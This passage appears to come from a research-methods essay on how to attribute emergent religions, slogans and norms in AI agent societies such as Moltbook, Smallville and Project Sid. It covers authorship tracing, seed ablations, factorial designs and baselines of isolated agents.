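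The earliest post matching Crustafarianism, dated January 29, reads, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Li takes the absurdity and the exact number as signs of a human joke. Li may be right, but the post announces a church that somebody had already designed, and only the owner's prompts and logs could show who designed it.

Correctly identifying who introduced a theme may explain little about how it later changed. AI-Noon, the prayer-reminder agent from which Eudaemon_0 borrowed *ikhlas* and *riya*, also introduced *isnād*, the chain of narrators by which Muslim scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. AI-Noon's owner had built religious material into its setup. Eudaemon_0 applied *isnād* to checking who had written and audited a piece of agent software, and a third agent, Kindred_Stardust, then applied it to whether an agent can trust its own memory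 files. The agents' posts show the idea changing as it passed between them, though their owners may have helped change it.

The case also shows how easily a trace can end at the wrong account. Lewis counted 4,618 later posts and comments by other agents that used the word, of which 1,431 named Eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon.

Li tried to measure how quickly human influence fades in a conversation by tracking the length of posts and replies. Average length dropped from 119 words in the opening post to 16 two replies down in threads from irregular accounts, and from 67 to 38 in threads from regular accounts. Li fitted half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 replies, respectively, to these curves. But length is a poor measure of influence, because a short reply can still carry on an owner's idea.

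### A third of the comments from four accounts

Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the 405,707 in Li's initial dataset. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds, and nearly all of their dated comments came on February 5. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The accounts were very likely coordinated, but Li also found that their comments were more varied than usual and acknowledges that there may have been several operators.

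The four accounts' share of comments is less certain than their coordination. They wrote a third of the comments in Li's final collection, but it contains only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted in the fortnight, so their share of the total may be much smaller. Still, anyone who counts comments to show how many agents hold a belief could be counting comments posted by one person's script.

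### The exposed database

All this assumes that the account named on a post wrote it, which was not a safe assumption during Moltbook's first days. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how a database key in the site's public code let outsiders pose as agents and edit posts. The database lacked the rules that should have limited what the key could do, so anyone who found the key could read every agent's login token. Wiz also changed an existing post to prove that outsiders could edit them.

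The site blocked this write access at 00:44 UTC on February 1. Every first post that Li dates is from January 28 to 30, so outsiders could have altered any of them. There is no evidence that anyone did, but no one can rule it out from a copy downloaded later.

Even after the hole was closed, readers couldn't be sure who wrote a post, because an owner could still post through an agent's account with an ordinary web request. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a post.

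Ownership records are little help in finding out what people wrote or prompted. Wiz found about 88 registered agents per owner, while a later count by Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all with a single agent. The two counts cover different sets of agents. One person can also open many X accounts, and 71% of the accounts in the later count had a default picture and no biography.

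Li's evidence rules out treating Moltbook as a crowd of independent, unprompted agents, because somebody coordinated a large block of comments and the platform suggested one of the most common themes. It is still unclear who wrote Crustafarianism or whether anyone asked for it. *Let There Be Claws* avoids claims about where the text came from for this reason, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its findings to text that looks agent-like.

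### Records that would settle authorship

A team that runs its own agents can avoid most of this guesswork. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers put their own agents on Moltbook and woke them every 20 minutes. That schedule allows 504 sessions a week, but each agent completed only about 400, and the researchers restarted some sessions by hand after server problems or rate limits. An outsider with only timestamps could mistake those restarts for human prompting.

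A new study should keep:

- every prompt exactly as the model received it, including the persona, memory notes, platform instructions and other agents' posts;
- what triggered each call: the timer, a mention or a person;
- every output and tool call, including failed and unpublished ones, with an identifier that links each post to the call that produced it;
- timestamps from a single clock, with the start and end of every outage;
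- every change a person makes to a file, post or setting, with the text before and after, kept apart from changes the agents make;
- dated copies of the platform's rules. When Moltbook capped newcomers' activity on February 8, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4, which could pass for a cultural shift if nobody had saved the rules.

The log should go to storage that agents and their operators can't edit. The investigator can then find where a phrase such as "the heartbeat is prayer" first appears in the prompts or outputs. If it first appears in an operator's instruction, a person supplied it. If it first appears in a model's output after a request for a religion, a person supplied the idea but not the words.

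Researchers who still want to use timing on public sites could calibrate it with such a log. Li calls for experiments in which the researchers know which agents people are prompting. They could leave some agents on a timer, prompt others by hand at recorded moments, and count how often the CoV misclassifies each kind.

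## Removing personas, world lore and framing prompts

An ablation tests whether a religion, norm or slogan depends on something people put into the society. The investigator uses the records to list every such seed, removes or replaces one, runs the society again from the start, and checks whether the religion, norm or slogan still appears. Each version needs many runs to allow for chance.

### Listing the seeds

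Seeds are easy to overlook. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents running on an early ChatGPT model. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent's job and relationships, and the software stored each phrase as a memory. The paragraph for John Lin, who runs a pharmacy, mentions that he and his friend Tom like to discuss local politics. When the two later talk about the mayoral election, they are partly following that line.

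Even a name can lead agents to repeat their training data. In Smallville, a neighbour described a resident named Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*.

A full list would include:

- names, personas, relationships and starting memories;
- the places, objects and history of the world;
- goals, and framing such as "build a new civilisation";
- the menu of actions (agents in *TerraLingua* can choose to give each other energy, which makes an energy-sharing scheme less surprising);
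- agents with special jobs, such as preachers;
- instructions that a platform sends again during the run.

Agents need some instructions to take part. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, offers a useful rule for telling these apart from instructions that steer the result. An instruction steers the result if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. The rule allows "Interact with neighbors" but not "demonstrate confirmation bias."

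### Deleting, replacing and swapping

Suppose a persona contains the line "You revere the lobster" and the society founds a lobster religion. Deleting the line can help test whether it caused the religion, but the deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text, which can change how much that text affects the model's output.

An agent without a persona still behaves like the polite assistant its developers trained it to be. Park and colleagues suspected that this training made their agents too cooperative. Isabella, an agent planning a party, rarely turned down other agents' suggestions, such as a Shakespeare reading, and later claimed to be very interested in literature. Deleting all the personas in a society also makes agents on the same model nearly identical, so the investigator can't tell whether the content of the personas mattered or only the differences between them.

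Replacing the line with a neutral one of equal length avoids some of these problems. Each agent could get a different neutral line, such as "You store the hammers". If the religion then disappears, prompt length is unlikely to be the cause.

The investigator can also swap in an unrelated seed, such as "You revere the heron". If the agents start a heron church with much the same tenets, the seed supplied only the animal, and the tenets came from something else. If they still worship a lobster, the lobster must have come from another seed or from the model's training. Swapping is often the most informative of the three because it shows which features of the result change with the seed.

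Any change of wording can affect a model, so the investigator should also run the society with a paraphrase of the original seed. The effect of removing the seed is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the effect of rewording it.

### A party and an election in Smallville

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news in Smallville. Isabella's memory included her plan to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m., and Sam's included his candidacy for mayor. After two days of game time, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Eight knew of the candidacy, including Sam, and 13 knew of the party, including Isabella.

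The researchers also searched each agent's memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and found that none of the agents had made up its knowledge, which is good evidence of transmission. Five of the twelve agents Isabella had invited came to the party. Of the other seven, three said they had other plans, and four expressed interest but had not planned to go.

The share of pairs that knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222. Here too, the seed persona paragraphs set the starting point by specifying who already knew whom.

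According to the abstract, all this grew from "only a single user-specified notion", the party. But the researchers had also given one agent, Maria, a crush on another, Klaus, and she invited him to the party. The seeds therefore supplied the occasion, time, place, host and one romance. Contact between the agents determined who heard about the party, who helped decorate the cafe and, in part, who came. The training text included the customs of a Valentine's party.

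Park and colleagues' ablations removed parts of the agents' software, such as memory and planning, to see how believable the agents' interview answers would be. A seed ablation would instead rerun the town with the party replaced by an invented festival to which every guest brings, say, an empty jar. If guests turned up with jars, the agents would have passed on a custom they could not have known from ordinary parties.

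### A parody religion in Project Sid

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) placed 500 agents in Minecraft. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts made them eager to convert others. The researchers counted an agent as a "direct" convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an "indirect" convert if it said only "Pasta" or "Spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the words reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

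This shows that religious vocabulary spread, but it is weak evidence that belief did. An agent that said "I don't believe in the Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, and one that said it wanted spaghetti for dinner would count as an indirect one. The growth is also partly due to the counting rule, which let agents move up the scale of conversion but never down. The results come from a single run, and there was no run without priests to measure how often agents mention pasta anyway.

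People supplied the religion, the missionaries and the wish to convert. The agents' contact supplied the route by which the words travelled.

The same run also produced topics that the researchers call spontaneous, such as environmental themes in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. But a model had generated a random personality for nearly every agent, and each town started with only about 33 agents, so a few agents in Clearwater with personalities suited to pranks might explain the difference. An investigator could swap the two towns' personas and see whether the pranks move to Woodhaven.

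*Project Sid* does swap one seed, the agents' goal, in a smaller experiment. Groups of 30 agents with the same personality had to create either an efficient village, a military society or an artistic village. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military society, and curators and collectors only in the artistic village, so the goal supplied much of the content. When the researchers removed the software that let agents form profiles of one another, the agents did not settle into different roles. This suggests that dividing up the work depended on knowing what others were doing, though each version had only three runs.

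The researchers concede that agents whose models learned from human knowledge cannot simulate the emergence of democracy or money from nothing. The concern is reasonable, but none of their experiments tested it.

### How many studies steer their agents

*The PIMMUR Principles* gives the best available estimate of how widespread these problems are. The September 11, 2026, version audits 576 studies in 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: the agents differ from one another (profile), affect one another (interaction) and remember what happened (memory); the prompts don't steer them (minimal control); the models can't tell what the experiment is about (unawareness); and the researchers compare the results with data on people (realism). According to the audit, 91.1% of studies failed at least one requirement, and 14 met all six.

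To measure steering, the auditors gave six frontier models each study's prompts and stated goal. On average, the models judged that 50.6% of the prompts contained steering. The abstract describes these as constraints that "pre-determined the outcome", which overstates the finding, because the models judged only whether the text could push agents towards the result. The 50.6% figure is also a rough estimate. The models disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6-Terra finding steering in 72% of cases and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 27%. On 33 simulations that people had also judged, the models' average agreement with them was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and models often mistook ordinary personality traits for steering.

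For the recognition test, the same six models read the instructions and tried to name the experiment and its expected outcome. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in an earlier pilot on 39 papers. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so the difference may be partly due to the choice of experiments. Testing the older models on the newer prompts would settle this.

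Two of the audit's categories are closest to claims about agent culture. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each requirement.

| Requirement | All studies (576) | Norms, institutions and culture (27) | Open-ended societies (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4 | 76.0 | 100 |
| Interaction | 92.6 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Memory | 83.5 | 81.0 | 100 |
| Minimal control | 46.7 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
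| Unawareness | 37.7 | 40.0 | 87.5 |
| Realism | 36.1 | 24.0 | 0 |

The percentages leave out studies with missing information, so those for open-ended societies may rest on as few as eight studies. (For steering and recognition, a study failed if at least three of the six models found a problem, which is why these rows don't match the averages above.)

Studies of norms often use experiments that models recognise. Open-ended societies rarely resemble a known experiment, but most of their prompts steer the agents. Passing the recognition test also doesn't rule out replaying training data, since an agent can follow the script for founding a religion even when there is no experiment to name. The score of zero for realism matters only if researchers claim that their agents behave like people.

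### Five experiments run again

The auditors also reran five published experiments after changing the features they objected to.

| Experiment | Change | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | deleted an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the news | 32.8% believed it |
| Friends and enemies | agents worked out relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt | 60.7% of trios were "balanced" | 34.4% were balanced |
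| Telephone game | deleted an instruction to pass messages on accurately | messages changed slowly | messages changed faster |
| Following the herd | a discussion replaced a count of other agents' answers | agents often switched answers | agents switched less, and in some set-ups the effect vanished |
| Network growth | conversations replaced a list of how many friends each agent had | a few agents had very many friends | the same pattern |

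Four of the five effects weakened and the fifth survived, although the auditors reran it with 300 agents instead of 2,500. Nearly a third of the agents still believed the fake news when nobody had told them to be biased. These changes are smaller than *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests when it says that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse". The auditors also selected experiments that had steering or recognition problems, so we can't infer from these results how the other 571 studies would fare.

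The fake-news experiment is the best example of a seed ablation. Besides deleting the instruction, the auditors reversed it, so that agents favoured information that contradicted their beliefs. Agents with no instruction behaved more like those with the reversed instruction than like those with the original. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap between agents with and without the original instruction was still 16.1 percentage points, down from 23.3.

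The friends-and-enemies experiment is evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. It was based on the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, in which, for example, the enemy of my enemy is my friend. With the original prompts, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the theory was harder to spot, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically kept both. When the auditors tested some of their changes separately, letting the agents talk made little difference, varying the personas lowered the share of balanced trios by 14 points, and hiding the theory lowered it by 26.

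### Personality and motivation in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* is unusual among studies of agent culture because it includes planned ablations. In the main version, agents have scores for personality traits such as openness and neuroticism, and a short prompt encourages them to understand their environment. Other versions leave out the scores, leave out the encouragement, or replace it with a prompt to be creative. The researchers ran each version five times.

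Agents in the main version wrote an average of 5.31 texts each for others to find. Without the encouragement they still wrote, but less, averaging 2.33 texts, and with the creativity prompt they averaged 9.62. Removing the encouragement left another cue to write in place, because the menu of actions still included creating a text.

The creative societies died out after 108 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version, apparently because their agents neglected food and reproduction. A society that dies so early has little time to develop traditions, so investigators should compare societies of the same age.

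Removing the personality scores left the average complexity of the texts unchanged at 0.68, but this measure covers features such as vocabulary and sentence structure and does not cover what the texts are about. In several runs, agents wrote guides that divided up work by personality, sending agents with high openness to explore and making neurotic ones responsible for safety. One text was titled "exploration_strategies_neuroticism". These categories come from the seed, and agents without personality scores would have little reason to use them. An ablation that measures only the amount or complexity of culture can miss such a dependence.

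### Identity files on Moltbook

Nobody has run a comparable ablation across Moltbook, but Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, tried to trace the topics discussed there to the agents' software. They analysed 361,605 posts by 47,379 agents and inspected the complete set-up of one agent, Corvus.

Before Corvus saw any post, its prompt contained about 25,300 tokens (words or word fragments) of instructions, tool descriptions, personality files and records. A typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. The personality file contained the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". Another file, which the software fetched at every heartbeat, contained an instruction to prioritise engagement over creating posts.

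Dube and colleagues propose four ways in which this set-up shapes what agents write:

- Files about the agent's identity and work lead it to write about itself. Such topics made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts.
- Posts by other agents enter the prompt only briefly and leave no lasting memory unless the agent saves something, which favours short, shallow exchanges.
- Lines about waking up without memories invite posts about mortality and identity.
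- Weaker cues prompt the model to draw analogies from its training, for example to Stoicism or Buddhism.

The line about waking up fresh is a plausible source for Crustafarianism's tenet "Memory is sacred".

A text's share of the prompt doesn't measure its influence. A one-line question at the end of a long document can determine the whole answer. If most agents have similar files, those files can't explain why one agent founds a religion and another discusses cryptocurrency.

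Dube and colleagues write that the analogy between checking software and authenticating sayings of the Prophet did not appear in any identity file. But they had inspected only one agent's files, and AI-Noon, which introduced *isnād* to Moltbook, probably did have a seed for the analogy.

Dube and colleagues suggest shortening the personality file or changing its content between sessions to see whether agents write less about themselves, but they did not run this test. Researchers could run it on their own agents by replacing the line about waking up fresh with an equally long one about, for example, the agent's filing system.

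### Testing three seeds together

Most of these ablations change one seed at a time, so they can miss cases where one seed's effect depends on another. The tax experiment in *Project Sid* is an example. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that set a 20% tax, while three others campaigned for or against taxation. When the agents could amend the constitution, payments moved in the direction of the campaign. In one run with opponents of taxation, the average payment fell from 20% to 9% of an agent's possessions. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed the same. The campaigners' effect therefore depended on the power to amend the law, which is a statistical interaction between the two seeds.

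A factorial design finds these dependences by testing every combination of seeds. In an invented example, twelve agents share a forum, and an investigator wants to know why they keep founding religions. There are three seeds:

- a persona, "You are a spiritual seeker";
- world lore, which places the forum in a ruined lighthouse;
- a framing prompt, "Found a civilisation".

When a seed is off, the investigator replaces it with a neutral text of the same length. Three seeds give 2³ = 8 combinations, each run 20 times. The last two columns show the number of runs, out of 20, in which at least half the agents profess the same religion.

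| Persona | Framing | Lore off | Lore on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2 | 2 |
| on | off | 3 | 4 |
| off | on | 4 | 5 |
| on | on | 15 | 16 |

To measure how the persona and the framing work together, the investigator calculates the effect of the persona twice, combining the runs with and without lore:

effect with framing = 31/40 − 9/40 = 55 percentage points

effect without framing = 7/40 − 4/40 = 7.5 percentage points

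The difference, 47.5 points, is the interaction between the two seeds. Its standard error is about 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The sample size is the number of runs, not agents, because agents in the same run influence each other.

The persona and the framing have a large effect only together, so changing one seed at a time would give confusing results. Removing the persona from the full set of seeds cuts the number of religions from 16 to 5, and removing the framing instead cuts it from 16 to 4. Those losses add up to 23, more than the original 16. But when there are no other seeds, adding the persona produces only one more religion and adding the framing produces only two more, so each appears to have little effect.

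The lighthouse barely affects how often religions appear, with 27 in the 80 runs that include it and 24 in the 80 that don't. But suppose 22 of those 27 religions worship light, compared with 3 of the other 24. The lore would then have little effect on whether the agents start a religion but a large effect on which religion they start, so the investigator needs to measure both.

Seeds can also substitute for each other. Suppose the persona alone and the framing alone each led to religions in 15 of 20 runs, both together in 16, and neither in 2. Someone who removed only the persona, then only the framing, would see religions survive both times and might conclude that neither seed mattered. Only the runs with neither seed would show that this was wrong. Likewise, when a paper reports that a phenomenon "survived" the removal of a prompt, another line that was left in may have produced it.

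The number of combinations doubles with each seed, so ten seeds would require 1,024. Replacing all the seeds at once takes fewer runs. If the religion appears just as often, none of them was necessary. If it becomes rarer, the investigator can restore the seeds in groups to find out which matter.

Testing only some of the combinations also saves money, but it can mislead. Suppose the investigator in the example tested each seed alone and all three together, and skipped the other four combinations. The estimated effect of the lighthouse would be

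(2 + 16)/40 − (3 + 4)/40 = 27.5 percentage points,

although its effect across the full design is less than 4 points. The only one of these combinations with both the persona and the framing also includes the lighthouse, so the lighthouse gets the credit for what they do together.

In the full design, religions still appeared in 4 of the 40 runs with neither the persona nor the framing, including 2 of the 20 with no seeds at all. The agents may have developed those religions together, or a single agent may have produced one from its prior and the others may have followed. Removing more seeds can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the investigator has to remove contact between the agents.

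## Comparing with agents that never talk to each other

Copies of one model can invent the same religion without reading each other's posts, because they share a prior. If that prior favours a lobster god, most of the copies will invent one. Before attributing a shared belief to contact between agents, an investigator has to know how much the copies would have agreed without it.

### How often copies match by chance

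Suppose each agent picks a sacred animal from five options, and the model picks option i with probability pᵢ. Two isolated copies with the same prompt choose independently, so both pick option i with probability pᵢ². Adding up the options gives the chance that they match:

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²

If the model picks the lobster with probability 0.6 and each of the other four animals with probability 0.1, the chance that two isolated copies pick the same animal is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. If all five animals are equally likely, the chance is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. An investigator who wrongly assumed equal probabilities would therefore expect only half the agreement that isolated copies show, and might attribute the rest to contact between agents.

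The error is larger for whole groups. Suppose a group of 12 counts as having a shared religion when at least half its members choose the same animal. Groups of isolated agents would meet this criterion about 84% of the time with the lopsided probabilities and about 10% with equal ones.

Agents with different personas pick each option with different probabilities. If one agent picks option i with probability pᵢ and another picks it with probability qᵢ, they match with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. This probability depends on their personas, so the isolated agents need the same mix of personas as the society.

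Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, but an investigator can estimate the chance of a match by running N isolated agents and counting how many pairs agree. If nᵢ agents pick option i, the estimate is

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1).

The simpler method of squaring the observed shares gives too high a value because it counts every answer as matching itself. With ten agents and the lopsided probabilities, it would give 0.46 on average instead of 0.40.

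The investigator can then calculate how much of the possible extra agreement appeared:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If agents in contact match 70% of the time, the result is 0.50 with the correct baseline and 0.63 with a baseline that assumes equal probabilities. Models can also favour a particular letter or the first item in a list, so experiments on naming conventions check the agents' first-round choices and shuffle the names.

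### How similar models' answers are

Real models can be more lopsided than this example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. A similarity near 1 means that two texts have nearly the same meaning, and a similarity near 0 means that they are unrelated. Answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models that had no contact with each other wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

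These scores make the models look more uniform than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their reference, and those score only about 0.11. Some convergence remains under the stricter comparison, because the same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

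Neither team has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. People, too, have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

Counting ideas is more useful than measuring similarity for research on agent culture. Schaeffer's team asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. Two random answers from this set would both be about rivers roughly 72% of the time (0.851²). Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this is close to a worst case. Still, if all the agents in a society described time as a river, their agreement would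 need no cultural explanation.

How often models give the same idea depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for the same metaphors from "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", or told the models to avoid the obvious choice, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. An investigator therefore needs to measure the baseline by giving the isolated agents the society's own prompts, rather than taking it from another study or from a general belief that models think alike.

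### From a single prompt to live contact

An agent in a society gets more attempts than a model answering one question. It also accumulates notes and reads more text, some of it from other agents. Five conditions add these differences step by step.

| Condition | What each agent reads | What it shares with live contact | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | the starting prompt, once | model, persona, world lore | the model writes it at the first attempt |
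| Isolated agents | its own notes and earlier output | also the memory software and number of calls | repeated attempts and memory are enough |
| Solo generation | text it has written to itself in place of messages | also a similar amount of writing to react to | extended reflection is enough |
| Scrambled messages | real messages from the wrong sender, time or run | also the length and style of other agents' messages | reading any agents is enough |
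| Live contact | messages from its actual partners | | |

In a hypothetical study, 12 agents tend a greenhouse. In 16 of 20 live runs, at least half of them end up using the slogan "Roots before leaves". The slogan reaches that level in 1 of 20 groups of 12 that the investigator assembles from independent single answers, 5 of 20 groups of isolated agents, 9 of 20 groups of solo writers and 10 of 20 groups that read scrambled messages.

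Contact seems to account for 15 of the 20 runs when the baseline is single answers, 11 when it is isolated agents, and only 6 when it is scrambled messages. The last difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so it remains uncertain even with 20 runs per condition.

Solo generation has its own effects on what agents write. An agent that keeps rereading its own text may exaggerate its habits, whereas a partner might have changed the subject. A slogan could therefore be more common among solo writers than in the live society, which would mean that contact suppressed it.

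The investigator also has to decide what "the same amount of work" means. *PACE* (2026), which separates the benefits of coordination from those of extra computation, matches conditions by tokens. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds. Each prompt has c tokens and each answer ℓ tokens, and from the second round on every agent also reads the previous answers of the other K − 1. One conversation then uses as many tokens as

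K × [T + (T − 1)(K − 1)ℓ / (c + ℓ)]

answers from a single agent. With ten agents, three rounds, 200-token prompts and 300-token answers, that is 138 single answers, although the conversation took only 30 calls. Matching by tokens is fair when the question is whether a conversation is worth its cost. For a slogan, it would give the lone agents 138 chances to invent it against the society's 30. Matching by calls is the better choice there, and the investigator should report tokens as well.

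*PACE* also argues that if all agents receive the same prompt, communication can't add information about the correct answer, because none of them knows anything about it that the others lack. This argument doesn't apply to choosing a slogan, which has no correct answer. An agent can learn which slogan the others happened to pick only from them, because that information isn't in any prompt.

### Scrambling the messages

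Few published studies shuffle or replay messages between agents. The closest is by Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, and concerns accuracy on difficult questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. They used teams of ten copies of a small model, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared four conditions:

- in live debate, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the nine others and revised its own answer, over three rounds;
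- in the scrambled condition, agents saw reasoning about unrelated problems;
- in self-correction, agents saw only their own previous answer, with the same instruction to revise it;
- in the baseline, one agent answered once.

Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was no more accurate. Agents often switched from their own answer to the most common one, at a rate that reached 85.5% in the worst configuration. Contact can therefore change what copies of a model write even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

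The scrambled condition shows whether extra text in the prompt is enough to change the answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the scrambled text isn't pure noise, because reasoning about another problem may contain a useful calculation or format. The condition is also harder to interpret in studies of culture. An agent can ignore reasoning that is obviously about the wrong problem, but on a forum where lobsters are a common topic, a misplaced post about lobsters might influence the reader just as much as the right one.

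What a scrambled-message control removes depends on how the investigator scrambles.

Showing agents messages from their own run under the wrong names disrupts relationships and reputations, but the agents still see all the local slogans, so ideas can spread as before.

Showing an agent messages from the wrong time in a run keeps the run's vocabulary but changes the order of events. Later messages may contain the finished religion, so an agent that reads them early could adopt it sooner than it would in the live society. Using only earlier messages avoids this.

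Messages from another run are usually the best control for testing whether a society developed something of its own, because they preserve the genre but remove the society's particular history. However, if every run produces a lobster religion, messages from another run will mention lobsters too. The comparison then shows only whether agents agree on details that vary between runs, such as the name of the god.

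A study of this kind could proceed as follows.

1. Record at least 20 live runs with the same seeds, including every message, its length and its time of delivery.
2. Start new societies. Whenever an agent would receive a message, deliver one of similar length from the same stage of a recorded run.
3. Draw each agent's messages from a different recorded run. If all twelve agents read the same recording, they may come to agree because they have the same reading matter, as viewers of one television programme might.
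4. Replace names and direct questions so that the messages don't look misdelivered. An agent that notices the mismatch may start writing about that.
5. Let the agents reply as usual, but deliver the replies to nobody.
6. Measure agreement within each society and between societies. If live contact creates local culture, agents in the same live society should agree more than agents from different ones, and this difference should shrink in the scrambled societies.

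One more condition would separate the effect of reading messages from the effect of conversation. All agents in a new society read the same recorded run, with its messages in the right order and from consistent senders, but cannot affect what comes next. If they adopt that run's slogan, exposure was enough to spread it. If only the live societies settle on a slogan, the agents probably had to adjust to each other.

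### SocCogEval: contact against solo writing

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, use almost the whole ladder of comparisons, but not the scrambled messages. In their experiment, SocCogEval, eight copies of a Qwen model form a committee that must divide a budget among five purposes. The budget is $10 million for community grants in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million for introducing AI at a company in the Riverton scenario. Half the agents receive a private brief that favours one set of values, and the other half receive a brief that favours another.

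In the contact condition, the agents form two separate groups of four and talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each agent completes a ten-question personality questionnaire that has nothing to do with budgets. The answers give scores from 1 to 5 on five traits. An agent's drift is the total change, ignoring direction:

drift = Σ |score after − score before|, summed over the five traits.

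Agents in the brief-only condition read their brief and complete the questionnaire twice, with no discussion in between. In the solo condition, each agent gets three private calls per round to reason about the budget, reconsider it from another angle and state its current view. The prompts forbid it to address or imagine another person. Each solo run uses 720 calls for writing and 240 for updating memory, the same as in the contact condition.

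| | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift, brief only (5 runs) | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Average drift, solo (5 runs) | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Average drift, contact (8 runs) | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Contact minus brief only | 0.917 (p = 0.0008) | 0.912 (p = 0.0039) |
| Solo minus brief only | 0.688 (p = 0.016) | 0.713 (p = 0.008) |
| Contact minus solo | 0.230 (p = 0.14) | 0.200 (p = 0.39) |

Without the solo condition, contact between agents would appear to have caused a drift of about 0.9. But the solo agents, who met nobody, drifted about three quarters as far. The remaining differences, 0.230 and 0.200, are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

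They aren't evidence that contact has no effect, either. The 95% intervals run from −0.03 to 0.48 in Greenfield and from −0.10 to 0.51 in Riverton, so contact could still account for half of the total. The average difference across the two scenarios is about 0.215, with a standard error of about 0.11 calculated from each run's published average. A modest effect of contact therefore looks more likely than not. To detect differences of this size reliably, Greenfield would need roughly 20 runs per condition and Riverton about 50.

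Some features of the experiment make the comparison less clean than the table suggests.

- The solo prompts tell agents to reconsider, which may itself move their answers. A solo condition that asked them only to continue might show less drift and leave more for contact to explain.
- The conditions match in the number of calls, but Zheng and colleagues had not saved the token counts for the contact runs. They also added the solo runs later, with different server settings.
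- Agents with neither a brief nor a discussion drifted by about 1.19 in Greenfield and 0.98 in Riverton, more than those with only a brief. There were just three such runs per scenario, but compared with them, contact adds only 0.49 and 0.65.

Part of the drift comes from the random choice of words, so the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off. The brief-only agents then gave the same answers both times, while contact still produced drifts of 1.227 and 1.094. The researchers did not repeat the solo condition this way, which would be an easy and useful next step.

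The size of the effect also varies by model. Contact raised drift by 1.645 and 1.289 in the two scenarios with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.112 and 0.003 with GPT-4.1-mini. Each scenario had eight contact runs and five brief-only runs. Neither model was tested in a solo condition, so the larger figures may again be mostly due to writing at length.

The questionnaire results are weak evidence about culture, however the comparison with solo writing turns out. Drift measures how far each agent moved, so it could be high even if all eight agents moved in different directions. Even if they all became more extraverted, they might not have learned it from each other. The results do support the conclusion in the paper's title, that agents that have interacted should not count as independent cases.

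A smaller analysis in the paper's appendix is closer to a test of culture. Every five rounds, the researchers asked the agents about their beliefs and compared the words in their answers. They subtracted the average word overlap between the two groups from the average overlap within groups, so a rising difference means each group was developing its own vocabulary.

| | Greenfield, round 5 to 30 | Riverton, round 5 to 30 |
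|---|---|---|
| Contact with briefs | 0.059 to 0.087 | 0.040 to 0.067 |
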